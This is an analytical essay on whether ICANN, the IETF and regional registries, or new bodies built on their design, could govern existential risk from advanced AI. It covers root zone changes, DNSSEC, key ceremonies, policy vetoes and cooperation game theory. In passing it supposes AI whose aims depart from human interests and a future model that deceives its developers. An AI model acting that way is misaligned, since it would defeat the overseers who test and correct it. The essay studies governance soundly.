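# Whether multistakeholder internet governance bodies can handle existential technological risk

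## What the internet bodies are and what handling an existential risk would take

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks that can exchange data because their owners share a few conventions. Every machine that others need to reach across the open internet has a unique numerical address, because otherwise traffic meant for one machine could end up at another. People remember words better than numbers, so the domain name system (DNS), a distributed directory, turns names such as example.org into addresses. ICANN gives the example of its own website, whose name stands in for 192.0.34.163. The root zone, at the top of the directory, is the single list that shows where to find .com, .org, .uk and every other ending. Protocols are the shared formats and procedures for exchanging data, and they let a phone from one manufacturer load a page from another manufacturer's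 server.

A handful of private non-profit bodies, rather than a treaty organisation, coordinate the internet through open participation, consensus and contracts. The network has grown to billions of users while they have coordinated it, which makes them a tempting model when a new technology seems to need worldwide rules. It is much less clear whether they, or new bodies on the same design, could handle a technology capable of ending human civilisation or permanently crippling it. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main case.

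### Who coordinates what

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's names and the top level of its numbers. ICANN says there would be no single global internet without such coordination. The first article of its bylaws, *Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, gives it four jobs. It coordinates the root zone and policy for names under generic endings such as .com. It helps to coordinate the root name servers, the machines that answer queries about the root zone. It allocates addresses, and the numbers that identify whole networks, at the highest level only. It keeps public tables of the values that protocols need, at the request of the people who write the protocols. An ICANN affiliate does the record-keeping part of this work, known as the IANA functions.

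Under the same article, ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission", may not regulate the services that use names and addresses or the content they carry, and holds no regulatory authority from any government. It can, however, sign and enforce contracts with registries (the operators of endings such as .org) and registrars (the companies that sell names in them). ICANN's *Spam, Phishing, and Website Content* (2017) states that these contracts oblige the companies to investigate and report abuse, but also concedes that ICANN cannot stop spam. Most of the case for ICANN as a model rests on this contractual power, though its inability to stop spam makes it seem an unlikely candidate for handling existential risk.

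The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), active since 1986, writes internet protocols such as TLS 1.3, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. It has no members, and anyone can join a mailing list. The IETF counts more than 7,000 people a year who write a document, take part in a list discussion or attend a meeting. They decide by rough consensus, which means that the group has addressed objections but not everyone has to agree. The IETF's standards are voluntary, and according to its introduction for newcomers, it does not aim to "control, or even patrol, the Internet". *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something for those who choose to do it, with no attempt to mandate or police its use. Manufacturers mostly follow the standards anyway, because equipment that departs from them may not work with everyone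 else's.

Five regional registries distribute internet addresses, roughly one each for Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe with the Middle East, Latin America, and North America. They are membership bodies, and many of their members are the network operators who need the addresses. The registries record who holds which addresses but do not carry traffic.

No person or entity runs the internet alone, according to the Internet Society's *Who Runs the Internet*, but outsiders sometimes take the Society itself for the manager. BGR, a technology news site, shared an infographic that placed it among six organisations that "secretly control the Web". InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, counts it in a network of organisations that run the web. *Internet Governance*, a University of Baltimore teaching slide, is more careful. It says that no one operates the internet and that the Society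 is the "closest thing" to an operator, though even that overstates the Society's role.

The Society's role is support and advocacy. *Why the UN's Next Decision on Internet Governance Matters for Everyone*, by its president, Sally Wentworth (2025), describes its community as building local networks in places that lack them, maintaining exchange points (sites where networks swap traffic directly), teaching technical skills and working with governments on policy. None of this gives the Society authority over anyone else's network. It is easy to assume otherwise because the Society has institutional ties to the bodies that matter. It owns the company that administers the IETF, the IETF appoints some of its trustees, and it owns the operator of .org. But owning the IETF's administrative company does not let the Society write the IETF's standards, which nobody has to adopt anyway.

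### Rules by participants and rules by states

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part directly, without a treaty as its basis. In multilateral governance, states make the rules, usually through treaties or the United Nations. An engineer can write a draft herself in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a multistakeholder body, but has to persuade a national delegation to propose her idea in a multilateral one.

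Treaties and multistakeholder bodies also differ in whom they bind. A state that ratifies a treaty takes on duties in international law and can impose matching duties on every company in its territory, including those that objected. A multistakeholder body binds only the parties that sign its contracts or choose its standards, unless a government makes others comply.

Governments have never fully chosen between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that closed in Tunis in 2005, they agreed that the international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and they called authority over internet-related public policy the sovereign right of states. But they also defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules and procedures that governments, the private sector and civil society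 develop and apply "in their respective roles", and they said the existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads day-to-day operations, had worked. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (December 2025) keeps that definition and says internet governance must remain "global and multi‑stakeholder in nature", but it also reaffirms the Tunis provisions, so the claim of sovereign right still stands.

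The Tunis meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) as a place for discussion. The summit asked it to discuss public policy, spread good practice, identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations. The founding text gives the forum no oversight function, makes its process non-binding and keeps it out of technical operations. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent and called for stable funding and staff. Its strongest step to increase the forum's influence was to call on UN bodies to take the forum's outcomes into account. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of researchers who follow these negotiations, considered the change of status the only notable result of the review and described it as part of a long and tense relationship between states and everyone else.

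Supporters say the model works. Wentworth points out that 2.2 billion people lacked an internet connection in 2025, down from more than 3.2 billion a decade earlier. Falling prices and ordinary commercial investment presumably account for much of this large drop. A more serious problem is that the figure measures progress toward a goal that almost everyone involved shares, whereas handling a dangerous technology means getting people to hold back when they would rather carry on.

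### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition covers extinction, an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

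Both definitions set a very high bar. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but Europe recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI whose aims depart from human interests at about one in ten. He offered these as rough personal judgments. Even a reader who finds them far too high can ask whether multistakeholder bodies could cope if a technology that posed such a risk arrived.

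An existential disaster is permanent by definition, so the internet bodies could not learn from one in their usual way. The IETF's motto is "rough consensus and running code", and the second half means that engineers try things, see what breaks and revise. Alvestrand valued failed experiments because a report of a failure can show others what to avoid. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error does not work for existential risks, because nobody would get to learn from the error. A body cannot wait until after the disaster to find out which rule was missing, but it can still learn from near misses, smaller accidents and controlled tests.

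The people who would bear the harm also include many who never took part in the decision. Open participation is the internet bodies' main claim to legitimacy. For a protocol the claim is fairly good, since those who care can take part and those who dislike the result can often use something else. But nobody can opt out of extinction, and people not yet born cannot take part in decisions made now. Access is also unequal among people alive today. The IETF works solely in English, and the UN General Assembly acknowledged in 2025 that measures are still needed to make participation from developing countries, particularly African ones, effective. Consensus shows only that the participants agree, which may not be enough when the risk is to everyone.

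Finally, with some technologies, one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explores this with a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. In such a world, it would hardly matter that nearly everyone behaved well. Existential risks do not have this feature by definition, and how far it applies to AI is disputed. Training the most capable models takes very large and expensive computing facilities, so the number of actors to watch may stay small for a time, but copying a finished model is far cheaper. Where one actor is enough, a ban on a world-ending experiment may achieve nothing even if 95 per cent of laboratories respect it, although the same level of adoption would be a great success for an internet security standard.

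### The five tasks

"Handling" is so vague a term that almost any institution could be said to handle such a risk. This section therefore breaks it into five tasks and considers a hypothetical case in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) has built a model that might help people make a pandemic virus.

1. Assess the danger. Testers find out whether the model gives an untrained person real help or only repeats what a textbook already offers.
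2. Set a binding rule. No company may release a model that fails the test, and this includes companies that opposed the rule.
3. Check compliance. Inspectors confirm that the model a company has put into service is the one it submitted for testing.
4. Stop those who refuse. Chip suppliers and data centres cut off a developer that releases a failed model anyway.
5. Act in time in an emergency. Somebody steals the model on a Saturday night, and by Sunday a person with the authority to do so has ordered every host to shut down the copies, and the hosts have obeyed.

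The five tasks can be split among several bodies. Scientists could assess the risk, a government could set binding rules, and a third organisation could inspect, as long as someone does each task and the work passes reliably from one body to the next. Partial success also has some value, because a respected assessment that persuades most developers lowers the risk even if no one can compel the rest. But doing one task well only partly makes up for neglecting another. Excellent testing, for example, is little use if a developer reads the results and ignores them.

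The last task looks like the worst fit for bodies that run on consensus. In the IETF's own mission statement, Alvestrand wrote that it is nearly impossible to get an informed consensus on a complex subject from several thousand people in a short time. His remedy was to choose leaders whom the community trusts, give them a clear mission and let them act without consulting everybody first. So the design allows quick decisions, but how well it works under strain has to be judged from the bodies' track record.

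### Existing bodies, or copies of them

People who ask whether internet governance could handle AI may mean either of two things, and the answers can differ.

The question may be whether existing bodies such as ICANN, the IETF, the regional registries or the Internet Society could take on the work themselves. Their current rules come close to ruling this out. ICANN's bylaws confine it to names, numbers and protocol tables. In Alvestrand's account of the IETF's principles, it should not try to lead where it lacks competence and cannot gather it, and it does not try to control functions for which it is not responsible. The Internet Society can campaign on any issue but has no authority over anyone. These bodies could rewrite their rules, but ICANN's contracts would still be with sellers of domain names, and taking away a company's domain name does not stop it from training a model. The existing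 bodies might reasonably contribute something narrower, such as standards for the message formats AI systems use to communicate.

Or they may mean new bodies of the same design, with open participation, decisions by consensus, and private contracts in place of a treaty. ICANN's bylaws would not constrain these bodies, because their founders could write a new charter with whatever mission they liked. The question is then whether the design can carry out the five tasks when some participants have strong reasons to resist. Anyone who cites ICANN's success as a reason to copy it needs to explain what produced that success. If it was openness and consensus, those may also work in a new body, but if it was control of the one root zone that everybody needs, the new body would have to control something equivalent in AI.

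### Why the evidence is indirect

No multistakeholder body has ever faced an existential risk, and a clean test of whether one could handle it is impossible even in principle. A failure would leave few people, if any, to study it, and after a success it would be hard to know whether the danger had ever been real.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect. The bodies' operating rules show what they may do, but not what they would do under pressure. The theory of cooperation predicts which kinds of problem voluntary rules can solve. Technical emergencies show how fast the bodies can act, and clashes with states, courts and owners show how independent they are. Measurements of how security measures have spread show how much persuasion can achieve without compulsion. Participants have inside knowledge of the bodies, but often also have a stake in the bodies' reputation. Nuclear, aviation and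 biological institutions offer a comparison with other designs. The closest evidence comes from current attempts to govern AI by similar means, including a new UN scientific panel and dialogue.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems milder than an existential risk, so failures are more informative than successes. A body that could not get a cheap and uncontroversial safeguard adopted within a decade seems unlikely to impose a costly one on unwilling companies in a year, but success with the cheap safeguard would be much weaker evidence that it could impose the costly one. The main objection is that people may cooperate harder when they believe their lives depend on it, and a record of ordinary problems can't show whether they would.

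## How names, addresses and standards are run

Internet governance bodies own very little of the internet. Their authority is mostly over what goes into a few shared records and who may change them.

### One change to the root zone

To replace one of its name servers, the non-profit that operates .org needs a new entry in the root zone. These servers answer queries about names ending in .org, and other computers find them through the root zone.

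To request a change, an employee logs into an online system run by the IANA staff, who keep the root zone's records. ICANN's internal instructions also let the staff enter requests that arrive by email, phone, fax or post. Each ending has a confidential list of people who can authorise changes. IANA's *Root Zone Management User Guide* explains that these people may have different permissions. One might be able to approve a new name server but not a change of control, which transfers the ending to a different manager.

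Under IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), the request then goes through seven steps.

1. IANA staff check that the request is complete and clear.
2. They test any technical change, and send faults back to the operator to fix.
3. The ending's contacts confirm that they agree to the change.
4. Staff check the request against special obligations and known regulatory requirements, which presumably include American sanctions law.
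5. They consider whether the change amounts to a change of control. If so, it has to meet the criteria of a separate process.
6. They repeat the technical tests, in case something has broken in the meantime.
7. The new entry goes into the root zone and the public database.

For a routine request like this one, the staff confirm that the right person is asking and that the change will work. They do not judge what people do with .org names.

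IANA shares the last step with Verisign, the American company that also operates .com and maintains the root zone under an agreement with ICANN. David Conrad, a former chief technology officer of ICANN, described the process on the mailing list of NANOG (2024), a group of North American network operators. IANA sends change requests to Verisign, which keeps the database. Verisign then produces a new copy of the root zone and distributes it to the root server operators. ICANN's *Simplified Flow Chart for Registry Changes at IANA*, an older draft, has an extra step in which a US government agency confirmed that IANA had followed the process. That step ended with American oversight in 2016.

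Twelve organisations operate the root servers, including Verisign, ICANN, NASA, the University of Maryland and non-profits in Sweden and the Netherlands. The engineer John Levine (2024) wrote that none of IANA, ICANN and Verisign has the authority to remove an operator. A working group was trying to design a way to do it, six years after the proposals that prompted the work. Levine did not expect a result soon, but he did not blame the group, because it would be easy to design something worse.

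Some users will not see the new entry as soon as the root servers have it. Resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, keep copies of earlier answers and may keep the root's entry for .org for up to two days. Resolver operators also use this root zone by choice. Any of them could load a different list, but almost none do because their users would then get different answers from everybody else. ICANN's influence over names depends on operators continuing to choose this root zone.

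### How a resolver checks an answer

The original domain name system gave resolvers no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. An attacker whose forged reply reached a resolver before the genuine one could send a bank's customers to a fake website. DNSSEC addresses this with digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a record, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

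This leaves the problem of knowing whether the public key is genuine, because an attacker could send a forged key along with a forged record. DNSSEC's solution is for each level of the directory to vouch for the level below. A resolver that looks up example.org works down from the top:

1. It starts with the root's public key, which it already has because software makers include it.
2. It uses that key to check the root zone's signature on a fingerprint of .org's key. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the key.
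3. It fetches .org's key, computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two.
4. It repeats the process one level down, using .org's key to check the fingerprint of example.org's key.
5. It uses example.org's key to check the signature on the address.

If a signature or fingerprint does not match, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. Engineers call this sequence of checks a chain of trust. It confirms that the record is the one the name's holder published, but the holder may still be a fraudster who has signed the address of a fraudulent website.

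The root has two kinds of key. Verisign holds a working key and uses it to sign each new version of the root zone. ICANN's affiliate holds a master key and uses it only to sign the root's list of keys, which certifies Verisign's working key for a few weeks at a time. The master key is hard to replace because every resolver that checks signatures starts from it and would need the new one.

### The key ceremony

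Someone who stole the master key and could intercept traffic would be able to forge an answer for any name. ICANN keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices, in safes at one site in California and another in Virginia. About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites to use the key, in an event called a key ceremony.

ICANN designed the arrangement in 2010 so that no small group could use the key alone. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community in different countries. Each officer has the physical key to a deposit box at the site that holds a credential for the signing device. The device works only with credentials from at least three of the seven. ICANN employees control the safes, and different people are responsible for the credential safe and the device safe. Seven more volunteers keep parts of the code that unlocks the backup. If ICANN lost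 both sites, five of them would have to come together to restore the key.

At the ceremony, an administrator works through a script line by line while a witness notes the time of each step. Auditors and a Verisign representative also attend. The participants take a signing device out of its safe, along with a laptop that has no network connection. Verisign has already sent a file with the working keys for the next quarter. Its representative reads out the file's fingerprint so everyone can confirm that nobody has swapped it. Three officers then activate the device, which signs the keys. The participants return the equipment to the safes in sealed, numbered bags. ICANN streams the event and publishes the script, the witness's notes, the video and the software.

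ICANN's root key ceremony is probably the closest thing in the internet system to how people would want a dangerous technology guarded. But the outsiders who attend are watching ICANN use a key it already has, with its full cooperation, and they have only one operation to watch, in one room, over a few hours. Confirming that a frontier developer has deployed the tested version of a model would mean inspecting many machines that belong to the developer, which may not want them inspected.

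### How an ICANN policy takes shape

ICANN makes its policies for generic domain endings, such as .com and .org, through the Generic Names Supporting Organization. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) give this organization a Council with twenty voting members in two houses. Registries and registrars, which have to obey the policies, hold six of the seven votes in the smaller house. In the larger house, commercial interests such as trademark owners and internet providers hold six of the thirteen votes, and non-commercial users hold another six. ICANN's nominating committee appoints the remaining voting member of each house.

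Suppose some members want registrars to do more to confirm who holds each name. Their proposal would go through these stages:

1. The Council, the Board or an advisory committee asks for an issue report. ICANN staff have 45 days to write a preliminary version, though they can request more time. It includes the general counsel's opinion on whether the subject falls within ICANN's mission. The public can comment before the staff finish it.
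2. The Council votes on whether to begin. For a subject within the mission, more than a third of each house is enough, or more than two-thirds of one house.
3. A working group writes an initial report, takes public comments and produces a final report.
4. The Council votes on the recommendations.
5. The Board gives the public at least 21 days' notice and votes.

Starting a policy is much easier than finishing one. Every recommendation needs a majority in both houses of the Council. Where the companies' contracts require a two-thirds Council vote before they take on new duties, the recommendation needs a supermajority, which means two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. Either way, at least four of the smaller house's seven members must vote in favour, so four company representatives can block any policy even if all thirteen members of the other house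 support it.

This veto is defensible for domain names, where the companies know best what will work and a bad compromise rarely does serious harm. If a new body for AI copied the rule, a handful of developers could block a safety test that everyone else wanted.

The Board has limited freedom to reject the Council's recommendations. If the Council passed a recommendation by a supermajority, the Board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors voting decide that it is not in the best interests of ICANN or its community. If they do, the Board must give its reasons and discuss them with the Council, which can send the recommendation back for another vote. If the Council passed it by less than a supermajority, a simple majority of the Board can reject it.

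The Council may also use an expedited process, but only for narrow questions that earlier work has already defined, not for emergencies. This process mainly saves the time of writing an issue report. The working group still produces two reports, and the Council and the Board still vote.

ICANN's main emergency power is in its contracts with registries and registrars. They allow the Board to impose a temporary policy by a two-thirds vote, without the Council, if it finds that the security or stability of the domain name system requires immediate action. The policy lasts for up to 90 days, and the Board can renew it for up to a year in total. Under ICANN's bylaws, the chair, the president or a quarter of the directors can call a special Board meeting with 48 hours' notice by email, and directors can waive the notice. The bylaws also require 21 days' notice for policies that substantially affect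 outsiders, and it is less clear how that rule fits with the emergency power. Even so, on paper the Board could probably bind every registry and registrar of generic endings within days.

### How the contracts enforce it

Votes by the Council and the Board are binding only because of these contracts, in which each registry and registrar of generic endings promises to follow policies that ICANN adopts later. Few companies would sign such a promise without limits, so the contracts and bylaws restrict it to listed subjects, mostly ones where the domain name system needs a common rule to stay open, secure and stable. The contracts also stop ICANN from using its policies to set the price of names.

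The obligations pass down through a chain of contracts. A registry takes orders only from registrars that ICANN has accredited. A registrar has to include certain terms in its contract with each customer, so ICANN's rules can bind customers who have never heard of ICANN. Under the standard registrar contract of 2013, a customer who does not answer a registrar's question about contact details within fifteen days is in breach and can lose the name. Customers also agree to arbitration if a trademark owner claims the name. If the arbitrators order a transfer, the registrar carries it out unless the customer goes to court in time.

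ICANN's compliance staff handle complaints and audit the companies. A registrar that breaks the rules typically receives a formal notice and has 21 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, ICANN can suspend its right to sell names or end its accreditation, and can move its customers to another registrar. The punishment is easier to use because customers keep their names, so it does little damage to anyone but the registrar. Cutting off a large AI developer would be harder if hospitals and banks relied on its model and had no ready substitute.

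Country-code endings such as .uk and .de account for more than a third of registered names, but the Council's policies do not apply to them, and many of their operators have only a loose agreement with ICANN or none at all. ICANN holds the companies that sell generic names to strict terms but has very little control over other operators.

ICANN gets most of its income, recently roughly $150 million a year, from fees on domain names. The standard contract it introduced for new domain endings in the early 2010s charged each registry a fixed $25,000 a year, plus 25 cents for each year of registration once the ending had enough names. For many years, registrars paid a further 18 cents per name, which they could pass on to the buyer. Address registries and country-code operators add small voluntary contributions.

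Because of these fees, ICANN does not have to ask governments for money, which is a considerable advantage over most international organisations. But it depends on sales by the companies it supervises, and Verisign pays the most. An ICANN for AI would need something similar to charge for, and if the money came from a few frontier developers, each would have a lot of leverage over it.

### The limit on ICANN's mission

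The ban on regulating services and content also limits what ICANN can put in its contracts. ICANN has no general power to tell a website's owner what to publish or a company what software to run.

The limit on ICANN's mission is somewhat flexible. The bylaws protect contract terms in force on 1 October 2016 from the objection that they exceed the mission. They also allow ICANN to negotiate and enforce "public interest commitments", which are a registry's promises about how it will run its domain ending, as long as these serve the mission. A generous reading might therefore allow some rules about harmful uses of domain names, but it is hard to see how any reading could cover the testing of AI models.

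Changing ICANN's mission would be slow. Amending the part of the bylaws that contains it requires the votes of three-quarters of all directors (twelve of sixteen) and the approval of the Empowered Community, an association of five groups that represent address registries, country-code operators, the generic names organisation, individual users and governments. These groups cannot formally propose amendments, though ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a discussion draft, sets out several ways for them to suggest one.

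The Board approved bylaw amendments on reviews of the IANA naming function on 3 May 2026, and ICANN (2026) notified the five groups on 11 May. According to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026), the group for address registries announced its support on 8 July, after finding that the changes had no operational effect on its community. If a group needs about two months to approve an amendment that barely affects it, an expansion into AI would presumably take much longer.

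### Who can overrule ICANN

Governments advise ICANN but do not run it. Under ICANN's bylaws, no government official may be a director, and governments give their advice through a Governmental Advisory Committee that any national government can join. If no committee member formally objects to a piece of advice, the Board can reject it only with at least 60 per cent of the vote, or ten directors if all sixteen are present. The Board then has to look for a compromise, and if it finds none, it explains its decision and goes ahead. If even one government formally objects, the Board still has to consider the advice but can reject it without the 60 per cent vote.

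So ten private individuals can overrule the agreed advice of every government on the committee. Supporters of the model would call this independence, and it does protect the root zone from political quarrels. This power would be much harder to defend if the decision concerned a technology that might kill those governments' citizens.

Anyone directly harmed by an alleged breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws can bring a claim under the Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration. The claimant and ICANN each choose one panellist, and those two choose a third. The panel examines the facts afresh and decides whether ICANN broke those rules, for instance by acting outside its mission. It must accept the Board's reasonable business judgments, even if another decision would have been better. The panel's decisions are binding, and courts can enforce them. The process does not cover disputes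 about who runs a country-code domain, or claims about IP addresses and protocol numbers.

The panel should decide within six months of the claim. A claimant who cannot wait can ask a single emergency panellist to recommend that ICANN suspend its decision, but must show that there would otherwise be no adequate remedy and that the balance of hardship clearly favours the claimant. This protection is sensible for a company that might lose its business, but in a body built to stop dangerous AI models, it could leave a model in use while lawyers argued over the order to withdraw it.

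The Empowered Community has stronger powers over the Board, including the power to remove individual directors, reject budgets and take ICANN to court. Each director other than the president signs a resignation letter in advance, which takes effect if the community removes that director. The community can also remove the whole Board except the president. One of its five groups must first accept a petition within 21 days, and at least two others must back it within the next seven. A public forum follows within 21 days, and the groups then have another 21 days to decide. The recall succeeds if at least four groups support it and no more than one objects. The whole process would take about ten weeks if each stage ran to its limit.

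Some of the checks on ICANN depend on people having time for them. Specific Reviews, for example, are periodic inquiries into ICANN's work by teams of up to 21 members. The Number Resource Organization (2026), which acts for the regional registries, circulated notice of an amendment that would create a temporary pause and reset of these reviews. In the same notice, it told the community that the Board had approved the next year's budgets, which the community could still reject.

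Nearly all these arrangements protect people from an ICANN Board that does too much, and they are weaker against one that does too little. The Independent Review Process covers failures to act only if they break ICANN's own rules. A recall takes ten weeks, which is too slow for an emergency that lasts a few days.

### Standards that bind no one

The IETF has no equivalent of ICANN's contracts. An engineer with an idea for a protocol posts a draft, and if enough people are interested, a working group takes it on. Most of the discussion happens on a mailing list. The group's chairs decide, without counting votes, when it has reached rough consensus. At meetings they have traditionally asked people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a rough idea of its support without producing a tally that could be treated as a result.

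Under IETF guidance from 2014, chairs should consider whether the group has dealt with an objection, not how many people share it. A hundred people who simply prefer another design need not stop a proposal that five people support, but a single engineer who finds a serious flaw can hold it up until the group has an answer. This seems a good way to assess a technical danger, because one person with a correct warning can outweigh a crowd. It works less well when nobody can test the objection. Engineers can often test whether a protocol leaks data, but they could argue indefinitely over whether a future AI model would deceive its developers.

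After the working group finishes the draft, everyone in the IETF has at least two weeks to comment. A steering group of technical managers then reviews the draft and decides whether to approve it as a standard. Anyone who thinks a chair misjudged the consensus can appeal to the manager responsible for the working group, then to the whole steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee of senior engineers.

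The IETF chooses these leaders through a nominating committee. Experienced participants volunteer for it, and a random draw picks ten of them, with no more than two from the same employer. The draw uses public random data, such as lottery results, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The ten voting members gather opinions and choose candidates, whom another body must confirm. Participants can also petition to recall a leader. A company cannot easily buy a leadership post under this system, though employers still pay for much of the time engineers give to the IETF.

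IETF standards are voluntary. The IETF can stop a disruptive participant from posting to its mailing lists, but it cannot penalize a manufacturer that ignores its standards. They become compulsory only when somebody with more power adopts them. For example, ICANN's contracts for new domain endings require registries to use DNSSEC and follow a list of other IETF standards. For AI, an open group of engineers could similarly write tests that a government or contracting body requires developers to pass.

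### The power of an address record

The regional registries have more power than the IETF, though it is indirect. IANA gives each registry large blocks of addresses to hand out to internet providers, companies and universities. Each region makes its own policy at meetings and on mailing lists open to anyone. Address holders sign an agreement and usually pay an annual fee. If a holder stops paying or obtained its addresses by fraud, the registry can revoke the registration and eventually give the addresses to someone else.

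Removing a network's record from a registry does not in itself disconnect the network. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and each neighbour decides whether to accept the announcement. Many operators consult registry records before deciding, so some may not carry traffic for a network without a valid record. Operators that do not check the records will still carry its traffic.

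The registries also issue digital certificates, which address holders use to sign statements about which network may announce their addresses. If a registry revokes a certificate, the announcement usually changes from "valid" to "not found", and most networks still accept announcements with that status. A registry's power therefore depends on how many independent operators use its records and how strictly they apply them. A public register of AI models that had passed a safety test would have the same weakness. It would stop an untested model only if data centres and customers consulted it and data centres were willing to turn business away.

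### Which of the five tasks these powers cover

The table sets out the formal powers of each body. All of them are confined to names, addresses or protocols.

| Task | ICANN | IETF | Regional registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Expert committees analyse threats and advise the Board | Open technical review of protocols | Can study threats to their own records |
| Set a binding rule | Yes, for registries and registrars of generic endings | No | Yes, for address holders under agreement |
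| Check compliance | Complaints and audits under contract | No | Checks on registration details |
| Stop those who refuse | Can end a contract or accreditation | No | Can remove a record, but other networks decide what follows |
| Act in time in an emergency | Temporary policy for up to a year | Can publish a fix but not order its use | Can change their own records |

ICANN has some version of all five powers, so a private body can hold them without a treaty. But ICANN can use them only on companies that want something it controls. Registrars obey ICANN because they cannot sell .com names without its accreditation. A frontier AI developer that lost its .com name could still offer its model under a country-code name or through another company's service.

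A new body of the same design might have advanced chips or space in large data centres as its equivalent of the root zone. Its charter would also have to avoid giving developers a veto like the one registries and registrars have in ICANN's Council.

ICANN's Board may have the authority to impose a temporary policy over a weekend, but the contracts cannot show whether directors would use it against the companies that fund ICANN, or how quickly those companies would comply.

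## What the theory of cooperation predicts

Most of the internet uses ICANN's root zone and the IETF's standards, although nobody has to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why. The same reasoning suggests that voluntary methods like these would do much worse in a race to build a dangerous technology.

### When leaving punishes the leaver

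Suppose two network operators each choose between two root zones. If they choose the same one, their customers can look up the same names, which is worth 10 to each operator. If they choose differently, each gets 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B uses root 1 | B uses root 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses root 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A uses root 2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If both operators use root 1, one that switches alone cuts its payoff from 10 to 0, so no one has to threaten it to make it stay. The same is true if both use root 2. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because neither operator can gain by changing its choice alone. Choosing a root is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making the same choice and no one gains by departing from it.

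The political scientist Arthur Stein, in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), called an arrangement self-enforcing if anyone who departs from it is immediately harmed by the departure itself, rather than by other people's retaliation. His examples include the common railway gauge in Western Europe and the use of English in air traffic control, which lets a pilot talk to controllers in a country whose language she does not know. The common root is self-enforcing in this sense. Leaving it secretly would also be pointless, because a name is useful only if other people's resolvers recognise it.

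With thousands of operators instead of two, an operator that leaves loses contact with all the others. This is a network effect, in which a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Operators comply with ICANN mostly because of network effects, which also explain why the IETF can function without enforcement.

A self-enforcing rule can still be unfair. If A runs root 1 and collects fees from it, the shared root might be worth 12 to A and only 8 to B. B would prefer a root of its own but stays, because it would get nothing by leaving by itself. Stein called arrangements that always favour the same party "coordination for the powerful". In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, a 2026 discussion on an internet industry website, Chris McElroy complained that he and others had created new domain endings on alternative roots, and that ICANN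 then invited applications for the same endings at about $180,000 each. He is openly bitter about ICANN, but his account fits the theory. Few computers used the alternative roots, so their creators had little to bargain with.

### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose two developers are building a powerful and dangerous technology. Each can restrain itself, by testing thoroughly and delaying release, or race ahead. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it captures the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0.

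| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help much, because a developer that believes the promise expects to get 4 by racing rather than 1.

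According to Stein, a convention is enough to solve a coordination problem, but a prisoner's dilemma needs an agreement that defines cheating, makes it visible and gives each party confidence that it can catch the others quickly. He pointed to the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and to the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market and had an elaborate system for monitoring its members. Of the five tasks, checking compliance and stopping those who refuse therefore matter little for a shared root but a great deal for a race.

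A treaty between states can also fail to solve a prisoner's dilemma. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary from the American research institute Resources for the Future written soon after the 2007 climate talks in Bali, noted that Canada was more than 30% over its emissions limit under the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol gave Canada no incentive to comply and the United States no incentive to join.

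In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticised scholars for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination problems call for different institutions and that the two models complement each other. People who want an ICANN for AI could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a method that worked on a coordination problem will also work on a race.

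### Does the threat of extinction change the game?

One objection is that the race table leaves out the catastrophe. If all developers knew that racing would kill everyone, none would race, and no institution would be needed to stop them. The dilemma persists only if developers think the danger is uncertain or small enough to be worth the risk.

In the table, a developer always gets 1 more from racing than from restraint. Suppose racing also adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A purely self-interested developer would then hold back only if it counted the catastrophe as a loss of more than 20, because 5% of 20 is 1. Its founders might well value their own lives more highly than that, but they might also think the added risk is far below five points. The developer would also ignore the loss to everyone else, including people not yet born, so it could find racing reasonable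 even when the gamble is terrible for the world.

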